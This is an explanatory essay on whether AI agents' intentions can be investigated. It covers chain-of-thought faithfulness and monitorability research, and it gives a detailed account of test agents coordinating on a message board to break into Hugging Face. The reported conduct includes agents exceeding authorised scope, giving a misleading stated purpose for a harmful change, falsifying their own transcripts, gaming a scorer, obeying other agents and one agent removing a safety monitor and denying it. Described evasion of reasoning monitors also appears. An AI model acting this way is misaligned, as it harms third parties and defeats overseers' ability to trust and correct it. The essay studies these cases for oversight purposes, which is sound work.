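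Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies after any number of replays. A cleaner with no aims could have a fixed habit of deleting folders only when a job has failed and nobody has been told. Nobody could use replays to tell it from a cleaner that wants to conceal its failures. But the company would have no reason to treat the two differently when deciding whether to run the cleaner again, since both would hide the next failure. The difference would matter only to someone who wanted to blame the cleaner for its motive.

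A single log can therefore fit different intentions, however completely it records outward actions. This is a much weaker reason to think that intentions cannot be investigated. If investigators can run the agent again, and can assume that it pursues its aims with ordinary competence, they can use replays to distinguish between aims that would lead it to act differently. A record of the agent's intentions made at the time would add most where nobody can run such replays, for instance because the provider has withdrawn the model or the company did not keep what the cleaner had read before 22:07.

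## Whether an agent's stated reasons can be believed

A record of the cleaner's intentions would help the company only if the cleaner had written the truth. Language-model agents make three kinds of statement about their reasons. A chain of thought is the text a model writes while reasoning, before it acts or answers. A declared plan is addressed to someone else, such as the planner or the readers of an intention record. An explanation is written after the action or answer, usually because somebody asked for it.

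| Statement | What the cleaner might write | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | "shop_tmp is probably a cache, and it is big enough" | It may leave out what really decided the choice |
| Declared plan | "I will delete the cache in /disk2/shop_tmp" | The agent may want its readers' approval |
| Later explanation | "I thought the folder was a cache" | The model knows the outcome and may no longer have its earlier reasoning |

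None of these is as reliable as a BDI agent's stored intention, which the program looks up in order to act. A language model reads its own chain of thought as it writes, so the text can affect what it does next. But the model might have issued the same command without that text, or for a reason the text omits. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) cites evidence that agents' written plans and stated reasons for using a tool may be plausible justifications rather than causes. This matters for investigators because operators increasingly use chains of thought as audit logs, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), and such audits are unsound if the text does not reflect the model's computation.

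### Planting a hint

Faithfulness is the degree to which stated reasoning reflects what determined the behaviour. Researchers can't usually observe what determined an answer, so they plant a cause of their own:

1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and note its answer.
2. They ask again, adding a hint that points to a different answer.
3. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

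Turpin and colleagues used this design in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). Adding text that suggested a wrong answer lowered the models' accuracy by up to 36 percentage points. The models argued for the suggested answer without mentioning the suggestion.

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) reports a similar test on models trained to reason at length. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to, and the models often invented false arguments for those answers. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes reasoning models that said they saw no hints while using them. Invented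 reasons are worse for an investigator than missing ones, because the investigator can't see that the real reason is absent.

Newer tests have found higher rates. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced one of 12 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
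| Only in the chain of thought | 55.4% |
| In both the chain of thought and the answer | 32.3% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

The chain of thought mentioned the hint in about 88% of cases, but the answer did so in only 33%. This suggests that what a model writes for its user can reveal much less than what it writes while reasoning, which is a reason to doubt declared plans and therefore intention records. The results do not show that models have become more candid since 2025, because the models and hints were different and the results varied widely between them.

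The hint test measures whether a model reports one influence on its answer, which is different from reporting its aim. Suppose the letters "tmp" in the folder's name led the mistaken cleaner to delete it, but its reasoning mentioned only the folder's size. The reasoning would be unfaithful even though the cleaner's only aim was to free space. Still, the test shows that when the text doesn't mention a motive, an investigator cannot safely conclude that the agent lacked it.

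Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the test is too strict, because a hint can shape the written steps without being named. Exame reports that, for some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other measures of faithfulness. Some such measures check whether the answer depends on the written steps. Tutek and colleagues, for example, make a model unlearn a step and see whether its answer changes. This is a good objection about reasoning in general, but it is less reassuring about motives. If the hiding cleaner wrote out steps to establish that it was allowed to delete the folder, and those steps affected its decision, its reasoning could pass such a measure without mentioning the botched compression run.

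People do badly at a similar test. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them gave position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that it had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour using common beliefs about its causes, much as an onlooker would. The shoppers had nothing to hide, so an inaccurate explanation from the cleaner would not by itself be a sign of concealment.

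### Knowing the risk and acting anyway

The hint tests mostly use exam questions, but some recent work looks at agents with tools. *Mind the GAP* (2026) counts cases in which an agent names a risk in its reasoning and makes the forbidden tool call anyway. The count is based on a search for set phrases, so it misses risks the agent describes in other words.

The UK AI Security Institute found something similar in simulated security exercises with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in a subset of runs chosen because they were more likely to go out of bounds, the model's reasoning always addressed which targets were within the limits of the exercise. The model still often went beyond those limits.

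Evidence like this would help the company identify a cleaner that accepted the loss. If the cleaner had written "this may be the live database" at 22:06 and deleted the folder at 22:07, it could hardly claim later that it had not considered the possibility. The sentence would be better evidence of what the cleaner foresaw than of its purpose, since the hiding cleaner might have written it too. It could also mislead out of context. Astra, for example, often considered that the exercise might be simulated, and an agent that believes this may expect its actions to do no real harm.

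### Measuring monitorability

OpenAI uses a broader measure than faithfulness. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* defines monitorability as the ability of a monitor to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour. The monitor is usually another language model. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, propose three types of test:

- In an intervention test, researchers change something in the agent's surroundings, such as adding a hint, and the monitor has to say whether the change affected the result.
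- In a process test, the task has only a few possible solutions, and the monitor has to identify the steps the agent took.
- In an outcome-property test, the monitor has to say whether the agent's output has some property that researchers can check independently, such as cheating on a coding task.

The score combines the share of positive cases that the monitor catches with the share of negative cases that it correctly clears:

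```
g-mean²  =  true positive rate  x  true negative rate
```

A monitor that catches 80% of cheating and clears 90% of honest work scores 0.72. One that accuses every agent scores 0.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card attributes most of the decline to shorter chains of thought, some of them empty or nearly so. In several tests, the gap mostly closed when OpenAI compared reasoning of equal length. It remained in two tests, one on destructive actions and one on health questions that included a patient's opinion. In both, the researchers made a change that shifted Astra's answers, but the rationale in its reasoning seemed independent of that change.

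In a test with impossible coding tasks, Astra often described a workaround as ordinary restructuring of the code, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol more openly described it as bypassing a constraint. OpenAI does not treat the wording as proof of deliberate concealment. An investigator would face the same ambiguity if the cleaner had described the deletion as "routine tidying".

The health questions also produced an exception to the pattern in the open-weight models. Astra's reasoning was less revealing than GPT-5.6 Sol's, but its final answers cited the patient's opinion more often. An investigator should therefore read both the reasoning and the final answers.

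A monitorability score measures how well a monitor can work out what an agent did or what affected it, which may not include why the agent acted. What an agent did and why are harder to separate when the action is ambiguous. OpenAI gives the example of a model that does badly at safety research. Its actions may not show whether it failed on purpose or lacked the ability, but its chain of thought might.

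A model that can control its reasoning text could also make that text less trustworthy. In March 2026 OpenAI published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. Six months later, Astra's system card reported that the model had followed instructions about its reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters, in 60.9% of chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens (words or parts of words) long. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 16.1% of cases, and GPT-5.5 Thinking in only 1.7%. Such control is not evidence of an intention to deceive. According to Inc. Russia (Инк), a later OpenAI study found that models with more control were no better at getting past monitors in some tests. OpenAI also says that Astra is more likely than its predecessor to respect security and safety restrictions.

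### Reasoning that a hard task requires

The best argument for reading chains of thought is that agents sometimes need them to complete a task. A language model can perform only a limited amount of computation for each token it writes, so to work through a longer problem it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that this gives overseers a valuable but fragile opportunity, because it is hard for an agent to leave out reasoning that a task requires.

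Later tests mostly support this. OpenAI found that models that think longer tend to be easier to monitor. It also found that a smaller model reasoning at length can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor, though it uses more computing power. It has seen no sign that Astra can conceal the reasoning a task requires inside unrelated text.

The argument is weaker for simple decisions. An agent may not need written reasoning to decide to delete one folder, but it probably would to organise a concealment over several days. The range of decisions that need no written reasoning is also growing, since Astra can do many more tasks without a chain of thought than earlier models could.

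Even incomplete reasoning can be informative. Suppose the company thinks it equally likely that the cleaner was hiding a failed job and that it was not. It reads the chain of thought and finds no mention of concealment. If an innocent cleaner would never mention concealment, the remaining chance that the cleaner was hiding something is

```
s / (1 + s)
```

where s is the chance that a hiding cleaner would leave its motive out. If hiding cleaners mentioned their motives as often as Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned hints, s would be 0.75 and the chance would fall only from 50% to 43%. At the rate of the 12 open-weight models, s would be about 0.12 and the chance would fall to 11%. Both figures are probably too optimistic, because an agent has more reason to leave out a motive it is hiding than a hint in an exam question. If the cleaner had instead written that it wanted the botched output gone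 before anyone saw it, that would be strong evidence at either rate, since an innocent cleaner would have little reason to write it.

An investigator needs to know how often the model leaves things out of its stated reasons. Korbak and colleagues asked developers to measure and report monitorability, and The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) says that under the EU's code of practice, developers file these reports with the European AI Office.

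Reading the reasoning can also make an investigation worse. Exame describes a UK test in which GPT-6.2 Astra looked for violations by GPT-6 Astra in a security simulation. The monitor missed 19% of the records with a violation when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI has not said how many records this covered or why the monitor did worse. A plausible rationale may have made the actions look acceptable. In other tests, reading the reasoning helped monitors catch problems they had missed. Until it is clear when reading the reasoning helps, it would be sensible to judge the actions first and read the reasons afterwards.

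### Training against the reasoning

Developers commonly train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) notes that DeepSeek-R1-Zero and Kimi K1.5 received rewards largely for correct final answers, whatever their reasoning contained. Such rewards give a model no direct incentive either to disguise its reasoning or to describe its reasons accurately.

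If the grader also lowered the score whenever the reasoning mentioned hiding a failure, the model could raise its score either by no longer hiding failures or by no longer mentioning that it hid them. After such training, a chain of thought that didn't mention concealment would be consistent with both outcomes. In *CoT Monitoring* (2025), OpenAI researchers tried penalising suspicious reasoning, and the model learned to leave out its intention to cheat but continued to cheat.

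OpenAI's stated practice is therefore to hide chains of thought from the automated graders used in training, but this has not always worked. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, says that graders saw the reasoning in some of the training of recent OpenAI models. Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the evidence that this had not damaged monitorability. Anthropic has made the same kind of mistake. Redwood's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* says that a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function for Claude Mythos, and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

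Hiding a model's reasoning from graders may not be enough to keep it monitorable. Astra's control over its reasoning increased during reinforcement learning, although OpenAI is fairly confident that it did no significant direct grading of that reasoning. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase this control. With better base models and some changes in architecture, models can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. The researchers call these measures imperfect proxies, but they expect models' chains of thought to become harder to monitor.

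The same problem would arise with intention records. If the company's supplier used the cleaner's entries to decide which behaviour to reward, the cleaner would learn to write acceptable entries. The company can still act on what it reads, for instance by withdrawing the cleaner's permission to delete folders, but it should keep the entries out of training if it wants to go on using them as evidence.

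### Checking a statement against other evidence

Statements about actions are the easiest to check. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes an agent that removed a safety monitor while moving some code, then told its user that it had not. The agent's changes proved the statement false but did not show why it had removed the monitor, and OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation yet. Omissions are harder to spot than false statements. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that its November 2026 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work.

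An investigator can check a stated reason against what the agent did next. Bratman's account of intention would lead us to expect a cleaner that was hiding its botched output to look for other copies of it. If the cleaner did so, its claim to have been clearing a cache would be hard to believe. This check works only if the agent later did something that we would not also expect under the rival explanations.

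An investigator can also use replay to test whether a stated belief mattered, by changing "this is a cache" in the cleaner's reasoning to "this is the live database" and letting the cleaner continue from there. If it still deletes the folder in most runs, the stated belief probably didn't determine its decision. This is the nearest equivalent to editing the stored intention of a BDI agent, although the model might react to the altered text as odd. OpenAI plans to investigate the removed monitor with paired tests and by repeatedly resampling the agent's actions from the same point. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives models opposing beliefs and compares their behaviour, which avoids relying on the models' own account of what they want.

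Investigators can also examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They run the model on many examples where they know whether a condition holds, then train a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise that condition from the activations. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI uses probes as the first layer of its monitoring. For the cleaner, the examples could be folders the model had good reason to believe were caches and folders it had good reason to believe were databases. The investigator would then give the model what it had read before 22:07 and see which group its activations resembled.

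A probe might support the claim "I thought it was a cache" by showing that the model represented the folder as a cache, but something else could still have caused the deletion. A probe for intentions is harder to build, because it needs examples in which researchers already know what the model intended. Smith and colleagues describe the same difficulty with deception detectors. Probing also requires access to the model's parameters, so a company that rents its cleaner's model from a provider would normally need the provider's help.

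## What investigators learned from the records of the Hugging Face incident

Outside investigators seldom get to read both the record of an agent's actions and the reasoning it wrote while acting. After a break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside investigators could read most of both.

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. The intruders were agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. In each exercise, an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but on 8 July some of them found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared software store. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used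 this message board and that about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories between 11 and 13 July.

### Hugging Face's own logs

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, locked the agents out on 13 July and announced the incident on 16 July. It could tell that the intruder was an AI agent, but apparently not whose agent it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the intruder had affected its data.

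Two days later an alert led OpenAI to suspicious activity on its own systems. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials because of the break-in. It had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI cites these matches as evidence that the two companies were investigating the same incident. Investigators used Hugging Face's records to establish what the intruder had done and OpenAI's to establish who had given it a task.

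The logs were less useful for working out why the agents acted. The agents were trying to get private datasets of earlier test runs, among other things. An agent might want such a dataset for its answers or for what it showed about how the test was marked, and Hugging Face's record of the download would look the same either way.

Some of the agents' actions came with a misleading statement of purpose. One agent submitted a harmful change to a private code repository and described it as temporary network diagnostics. Wijk and colleagues list this among the strongest examples they found of agents trying to mislead people. They add that a second AI-assisted review judged the agent less harshly, because other agents had approved the change and the agent may have thought that the repository's owner had too.

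### OpenAI's account in July

OpenAI (2026) published its first account on 21 July, a day after making the connection, and wrote that "all evidence suggests" the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym". According to OpenAI, the models had guessed that Hugging Face might hold solutions and had broken in to get them. Platformer wrote more bluntly, in *A big week for AI denialism*, that the models had meant to "steal the answers".

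This was a reasonable inference. If agents taking a test break into a place that may hold the answers, anyone who assumes they are competent will suppose they wanted the answers. But "all evidence" was a strong phrase for an investigation that had barely begun, and it did not satisfy others in the industry. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) quotes the question "How did it rationalize its behavior?" Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details so that others could study them, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

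### What the messages and transcripts added

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research. OpenAI gave them the contents of the message board (more than 70,000 messages and files) and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and raw chain of thought. In their report of 26 August, they conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn the workings of the scorer, the program that marks the exercises.

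Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any exercise, so they did not need Hugging Face to get the flags. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and they took it to mean that the scorer would reject any flag not obtained through the specified flaw. Many of the agents could not meet that requirement, because an estimated 30–40% of the programs cannot be broken into that way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that 93% of the exercises discussed on the board had never been solved by any of the company's models. The agents therefore looked for a way to make their flags seem honestly obtained, and they hoped to find clues at Hugging Face.

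They were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so they could have passed by submitting what they already had.

To see how common each motive was, Wijk and colleagues had AI agents review the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack on the morning of 11 July, during the hour when the most agents joined. Most of the 100 had several motives.

| Reason found in the transcript | Agents out of 100 |
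|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of earlier test runs | 89 |
| Credentials or infrastructure to share | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These figures support more of the July account than the headline conclusion suggests, since 89 of the agents showed some interest in solutions or earlier runs. Classified by a single main motive, about 60% of the agents were interested in the scorer and about 30% in solutions or earlier runs. This division is uncertain because an agent could read earlier runs to learn about the scorer. Wijk and colleagues say they had no time to check the classifications carefully.

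Many agents had no clear idea of how the attack would help them. The agent that first ran code on Hugging Face's servers reasoned that records of earlier runs might contain something new, and that it had enough budget left to "help broader ecosystem". An investigator could not give this agent a single precise goal without inventing one.

In its August account, OpenAI kept part of its July explanation and still called looking up solutions online "a primary driver" of the incident. It also said that most agents already had the flag, and that in many cases they kept attacking Hugging Face days after finding it because of their ideas about what the scorer checked. The two motives may have mattered at different stages. The search for solutions helps explain why agents turned to outside services, while their ideas about the scorer explain why they continued after finding the flag.

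The messages alone would have cast doubt on the July account. Agents posted on the board that they could calculate the flags, and one wrote that capturing a flag was "NECESSARY NOT SUFFICIENT". A complete event log includes messages, so in this case the log contained good evidence of what the agents believed.

The messages were hard to interpret without the transcripts. Wijk and colleagues at first thought "PHASEONE", which appeared in many messages, was a stage of some joint project. On their third visit, when they had a nearly complete set of transcripts, they learned that it was usually the name of one of the main organisers, an agent that had given hundreds of assignments to others.

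### Agents that knew and agents that declined

Under ExploitGym's instructions, each agent was to use only the specified flaw. In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found strong evidence that agents often recognised that they or others were doing something unintended. They found no agent that concluded attacking Hugging Face was part of the exercise. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

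A chain of thought can leave out an agent's real reasons, but this is less of a concern when an agent writes that its own conduct is out of bounds, because it has little to gain from saying so. The agents also seem to have given little thought to who might read their reasoning. Many wanted to change the record of their actions to satisfy the scorer, but Wijk and colleagues found no evidence that agents planned to disguise their reasoning, and are not sure why.

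Such knowledge may matter in law. The security expert Marcus Hutchins says in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that the offence is "knowingly" hacking a website, though he was discussing OpenAI's position, not its agents'.

Agents that recognised the limit rarely changed what they did. Of 533 agents that were already using the message board, more than 90% joined the attack. A few stayed out, including one that saw another agent's uploads to Hugging Face as malicious and decided to avoid them. OpenAI quotes an agent that said "We won't" after calling the attack "clearly unethical".

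Other agents went further but still refused some actions. One could have restarted or deleted Hugging Face's machines and held back on ethical grounds, but it kept using stolen credentials. Another asked the board whether it could email a dataset's owner to request access. A third agent vetoed the email as manipulation of a real person, and the agent that had asked complied. Wijk and colleagues think the agent that vetoed the email was probably also taking part in the attack.

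An agent's position could also change within minutes. In OpenAI's account, one agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took the message as authorisation and carried on. If the first agent had filled in an intention record when it paused, and nobody had required it to update the record, the record would have shown that it declined.

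In all the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that did. Some thought it was not their task, and others saw no easy way to do it.

Hugging Face could not have learned any of this from its own logs, because an agent that stayed out of its systems left no entry, and an agent that chose not to delete a machine left the same entries as one that never considered deleting it.

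### How far to trust the findings

Wijk and colleagues planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so GPT-5.6 Sol agents did most of the reading and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The agents made mistakes that nobody caught for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another reported differences between two datasets that did not exist. They also often adopted the point of view of the agent whose records they were reading. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues cannot rule out that it misled them, although they noticed no lies.

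The records were incomplete. OpenAI estimated that the first 285 or so transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity, so it invited the investigators back to examine a larger set. To test that set, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They traced 93 to the exact action and six more to a likely author. They estimate that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. The reconstructed times were mostly accurate to within a minute, but a few may be off by hours, which could put a supposed cause after its effect.

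Wijk and colleagues also found that some agents had falsified entries in their own transcripts. The cases they detected were small and obvious tests, but more careful falsification would have been harder to find.

The investigators could not question the main model or run it again, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said that its own researchers had no access to it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it prevented replays that could have shown whether an agent would still have attacked Hugging Face if it had known that the scorer checked only the flag.

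OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, one of them added at OpenAI's request. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could redact any non-public information. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts of reasoning, so the report paraphrases many other passages. The investigators say the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They also admit that they considered whether their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their judgements.

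The best-supported finding is that the agents already had the flags. It appears in the messages, the transcripts and OpenAI's report, although OpenAI drew partly on the outside investigation, so its report is not fully independent evidence. The percentages for each motive are much less reliable because they depend on one unchecked classification by a model with a record of errors.

### What each view can claim

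The identification of the intruder supports the causal view, because the two companies made it by matching credentials, an account and a server name. Much of the repair supports it too. OpenAI had wiped an earlier message board on 6 July when it rebuilt the software store, but the agents had a new one two days later. A different board was already in use five hours before the main one appeared. The agent that founded the main board therefore may not have made a decisive difference, because others could have organised the attack elsewhere. The shared store was a better place to intervene, and OpenAI removed it from the agents' research environment without needing to know what any agent intended.

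Other repairs did depend on the motive. If the agents had acted only to get answers, OpenAI could have focused on blocking access to answers, but that would not have addressed agents that already had the flags. In the later account, the likely causes were impossible exercises and agents that never give up. OpenAI now plans to reward models for recognising a broken task and for asking for help or stopping safely.

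The flags are a good example for the view that investigators can work out agents' intentions. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner test whether an agent intends an outcome by considering whether it would still act if that outcome were already settled. The agents already had the flags and attacked anyway, so getting the flags cannot have been their reason. The agent that handed out so many assignments is a weaker example. It hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the programs in the exercises, and it seemed to lose interest when other agents found no connection. However, its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may instead have run out of budget.

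The case also shows that inferring agents' reasons requires knowing what they believed. The agents attacked because of a false belief about how OpenAI's scorer worked, and investigators learned of that belief because the agents had written it down. An investigator who knew how the scorer worked, and assumed the agents did too, would have found no reason for the attack.

This supports the view that agents must record what they intend, or at least what they believe. But nobody had asked these agents to record their intentions. The useful statements were in their private reasoning and their messages to one another, while the description written for Hugging Face's staff was misleading. If the agents had been required to record their intentions for the company, the record might have been more like that description than like their private reasoning.

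The agents can be judged most quickly on the duty view, because each one that joined the attack broke the instruction to use only the specified flaw, whatever its motive. Many seem to have treated the instruction as information about how their work would be graded, and so put their effort into appearing to comply.

The same view also applies to OpenAI's own omissions. One of its teams saw message-board activity in late May. On 27 June, according to OpenAI's technical report, responders traced suspicious activity to agents on ExploitGym that were using such a board, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI already monitored the chains of thought in many of its training runs, but not in these evaluations. It believes that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Leaving the monitors off was a breach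 only if someone had the job of running them. OpenAI has since made explicit that responders are expected to pause the activity after the most severe alerts, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Checking whether each agent breached its duties is less useful for telling the agents apart. The agent that refused to delete Hugging Face's machines broke the same instruction as the agents that had no objection to deleting them, so an auditor who checked only for breaches would treat them alike.

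## When no single agent intended the outcome

The agents that attacked Hugging Face intended to break in, whatever else they wanted. In other cases, an investigator could have a complete and honest record of every agent's intentions and still find no agent that intended the harm.

### Three agents and one server

Suppose a server fails if its load goes above 100. At 14:00 it carries a load of 20. Three agents that write reports for different departments each read that figure, conclude that the others are idle, and start a job that adds 30.

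```
what each agent expects     20 + 30            =   50
what happens                20 + 30 + 30 + 30  =  110   server fails
with any one job missing    20 + 30 + 30       =   80   server keeps running
```

Each job passes the but-for test, so each agent has a degree of responsibility of 1. None of the agents intended or foresaw the failure. Their intention records would be identical, each listing an intention to write a report, an expected load of 50, and a belief that the others are idle. An engineer could use these records to find the false belief and trace it to a load figure that leaves out jobs about to start, but could not use them to identify a culprit.

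The measure of individual blameworthiness would not identify a responsible agent either. Each agent believed the server would survive whatever that agent did, so each scores 0 when the measure is applied to its own beliefs.

### Blame for a group

*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) discusses 100 fishermen who share a lake. If at least ten overfish, all the fish will die. Each fisherman expects ten others to overfish anyway, so he overfishes too, and the fish die. Each has a blameworthiness close to 0 because he thought he could make no difference. Unlike the server agents, the fishermen foresaw the harm, but in both cases the individual scores are tiny even though the group could have avoided the harm.

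Friedenberg and Halpern therefore compare what happened with what the group could have arranged:

```
d            =  max(0, P(outcome as things stood) - P(outcome if the group coordinates))
blame(group) =  d x (N - extra cost of coordinating) / N
```

The group's blame score is the highest score that any feasible way of coordinating would give it. As in the individual measure, N sets how heavily costs count. If the fishermen have no common language, the cost of coordinating is so high that the group's score is close to 0. The score is high if they could have fined anyone who overfished at low cost, whether or not they would have wanted to.

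The result for the server depends on whose probabilities we use. On the agents' own beliefs, the chance of failure was 0 to begin with, so the group's blame is also 0. Suppose instead that, as the individual measure also allows, we use the beliefs a reasonable agent should have had, and that such an agent would have put the chance of all three jobs overlapping at 0.5. Any two agents could have removed the risk by telling each other their plans and taking turns, at a cost of 1 each, because the load would then never have gone above 80. An agent acting alone could have removed it only by giving up its job, at a cost of 8. If N is 10, the scores are:

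```
one agent     0.5 x (10 - 8) / 10  =  0.1
two agents    0.5 x (10 - 2) / 10  =  0.4
all three     0.5 x (10 - 2) / 10  =  0.4
```

If the agents had no way to exchange messages, every group would score 0.1.

Friedenberg and Halpern use the Shapley value to divide the blame among the three agents. It is the average amount each agent adds to the group's blame when the agents join one at a time, taken over every possible order. The first to join adds 0.1, the second adds 0.3, and the last adds nothing. Each agent takes each place equally often, so each gets a third of 0.4, or about 0.13. These shares add up to the group's blame, whereas the three degrees of responsibility add up to 3.

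Agents in different positions get different shares of the blame. In another of the paper's examples, a committee of seven needs four votes to pass a bill, and five members vote no. For one of the five, changing her vote would have had a cost of 2,000, and her share is 0.073. If the cost had been 500, her share would have been 0.120, although the group's total would still have been 0.390. A member who voted yes gets 0.022, because she could have put pressure on the others. By the same reasoning, an agent that did its own job properly could get some blame for failing to warn the rest.

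The definition's main weakness is its requirement that the shares add up to the whole. Friedenberg and Halpern cite the philosopher David Cooper, who compared collective responsibility to a stew whose flavour comes from the combination and not in fixed amounts from each ingredient. For the server, equal shares are harmless because the agents' positions were identical. For the lost database, no one knows enough to justify a precise division. The definition also gives each agent only one action, so it does not yet cover agents that act in a series of steps.

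### Whether responsibility can vanish

Philosophers use the term "responsibility void" for an outcome that results from several people's actions but for which none of them is responsible. Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation* (2018), ask when this can happen. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's summary of their conditions for responsibility, an agent must have intended its action, but not necessarily the outcome, so the server agents' lack of intent to overload anything does not excuse them.

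The agents may have a better excuse if they had no reasonable opportunity to do otherwise, meaning no alternative with a smaller chance of contributing to the outcome. In Braham and van Hees's example, two friends agree to meet but forget to specify Grand Central Station or Café Central. Each picks a place, and they miss each other. Neither is responsible for the missed meeting, because the other choice was just as likely to fail.

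False beliefs can also produce a void. If everyone has a false but justified belief that rules out the harm, nobody has a reason to choose differently, and nobody is responsible. This applies to the server case if the agents were justified in relying on the load figure. If the server's documentation warned that the figure was a minute old, each agent could have waited and checked again, so there would be no void. An intention record would show what the agents believed, but an investigator would still have to determine whether the belief was justified.

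A third kind of responsibility void depends on what the rules permit. *The problem of no hands* (Duijf and Van De Putte, 2021) describes a three-member committee that will interview a candidate if separate majorities approve of her research, her teaching and her administrative ability. Each member says no on a different point. Every point passes by two votes to one, so the committee invites a candidate whom every member would have rejected. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) observes that voters in such cases can defend themselves by pointing to their own consistent votes. Perfect individual records would then help everyone deny responsibility. Three checking agents could similarly approve a deletion that each would have rejected, if they voted separately on whether a folder is old, unused and backed up.

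The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that nobody is responsible in such cases. Braham and van Hees reply that each member could have voted no on every point, so this responsibility void arises only if members must vote as they really think. Duijf and Van De Putte agree about this committee but prove that some other procedures can leave a responsibility void even when members may vote tactically.

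Braham and van Hees once thought voids too rare to matter much, and their *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2009) calls general conclusions about missing responsibility too quick. By 2018 they accepted that their arguments for this were not very convincing outside committees. They also proved that a procedure without a dictator, meaning someone who can force any outcome, cannot guarantee both of the following:

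- Somebody is responsible for every feature of every outcome.
- Everyone who is responsible for part of an outcome is responsible for the same features of it.

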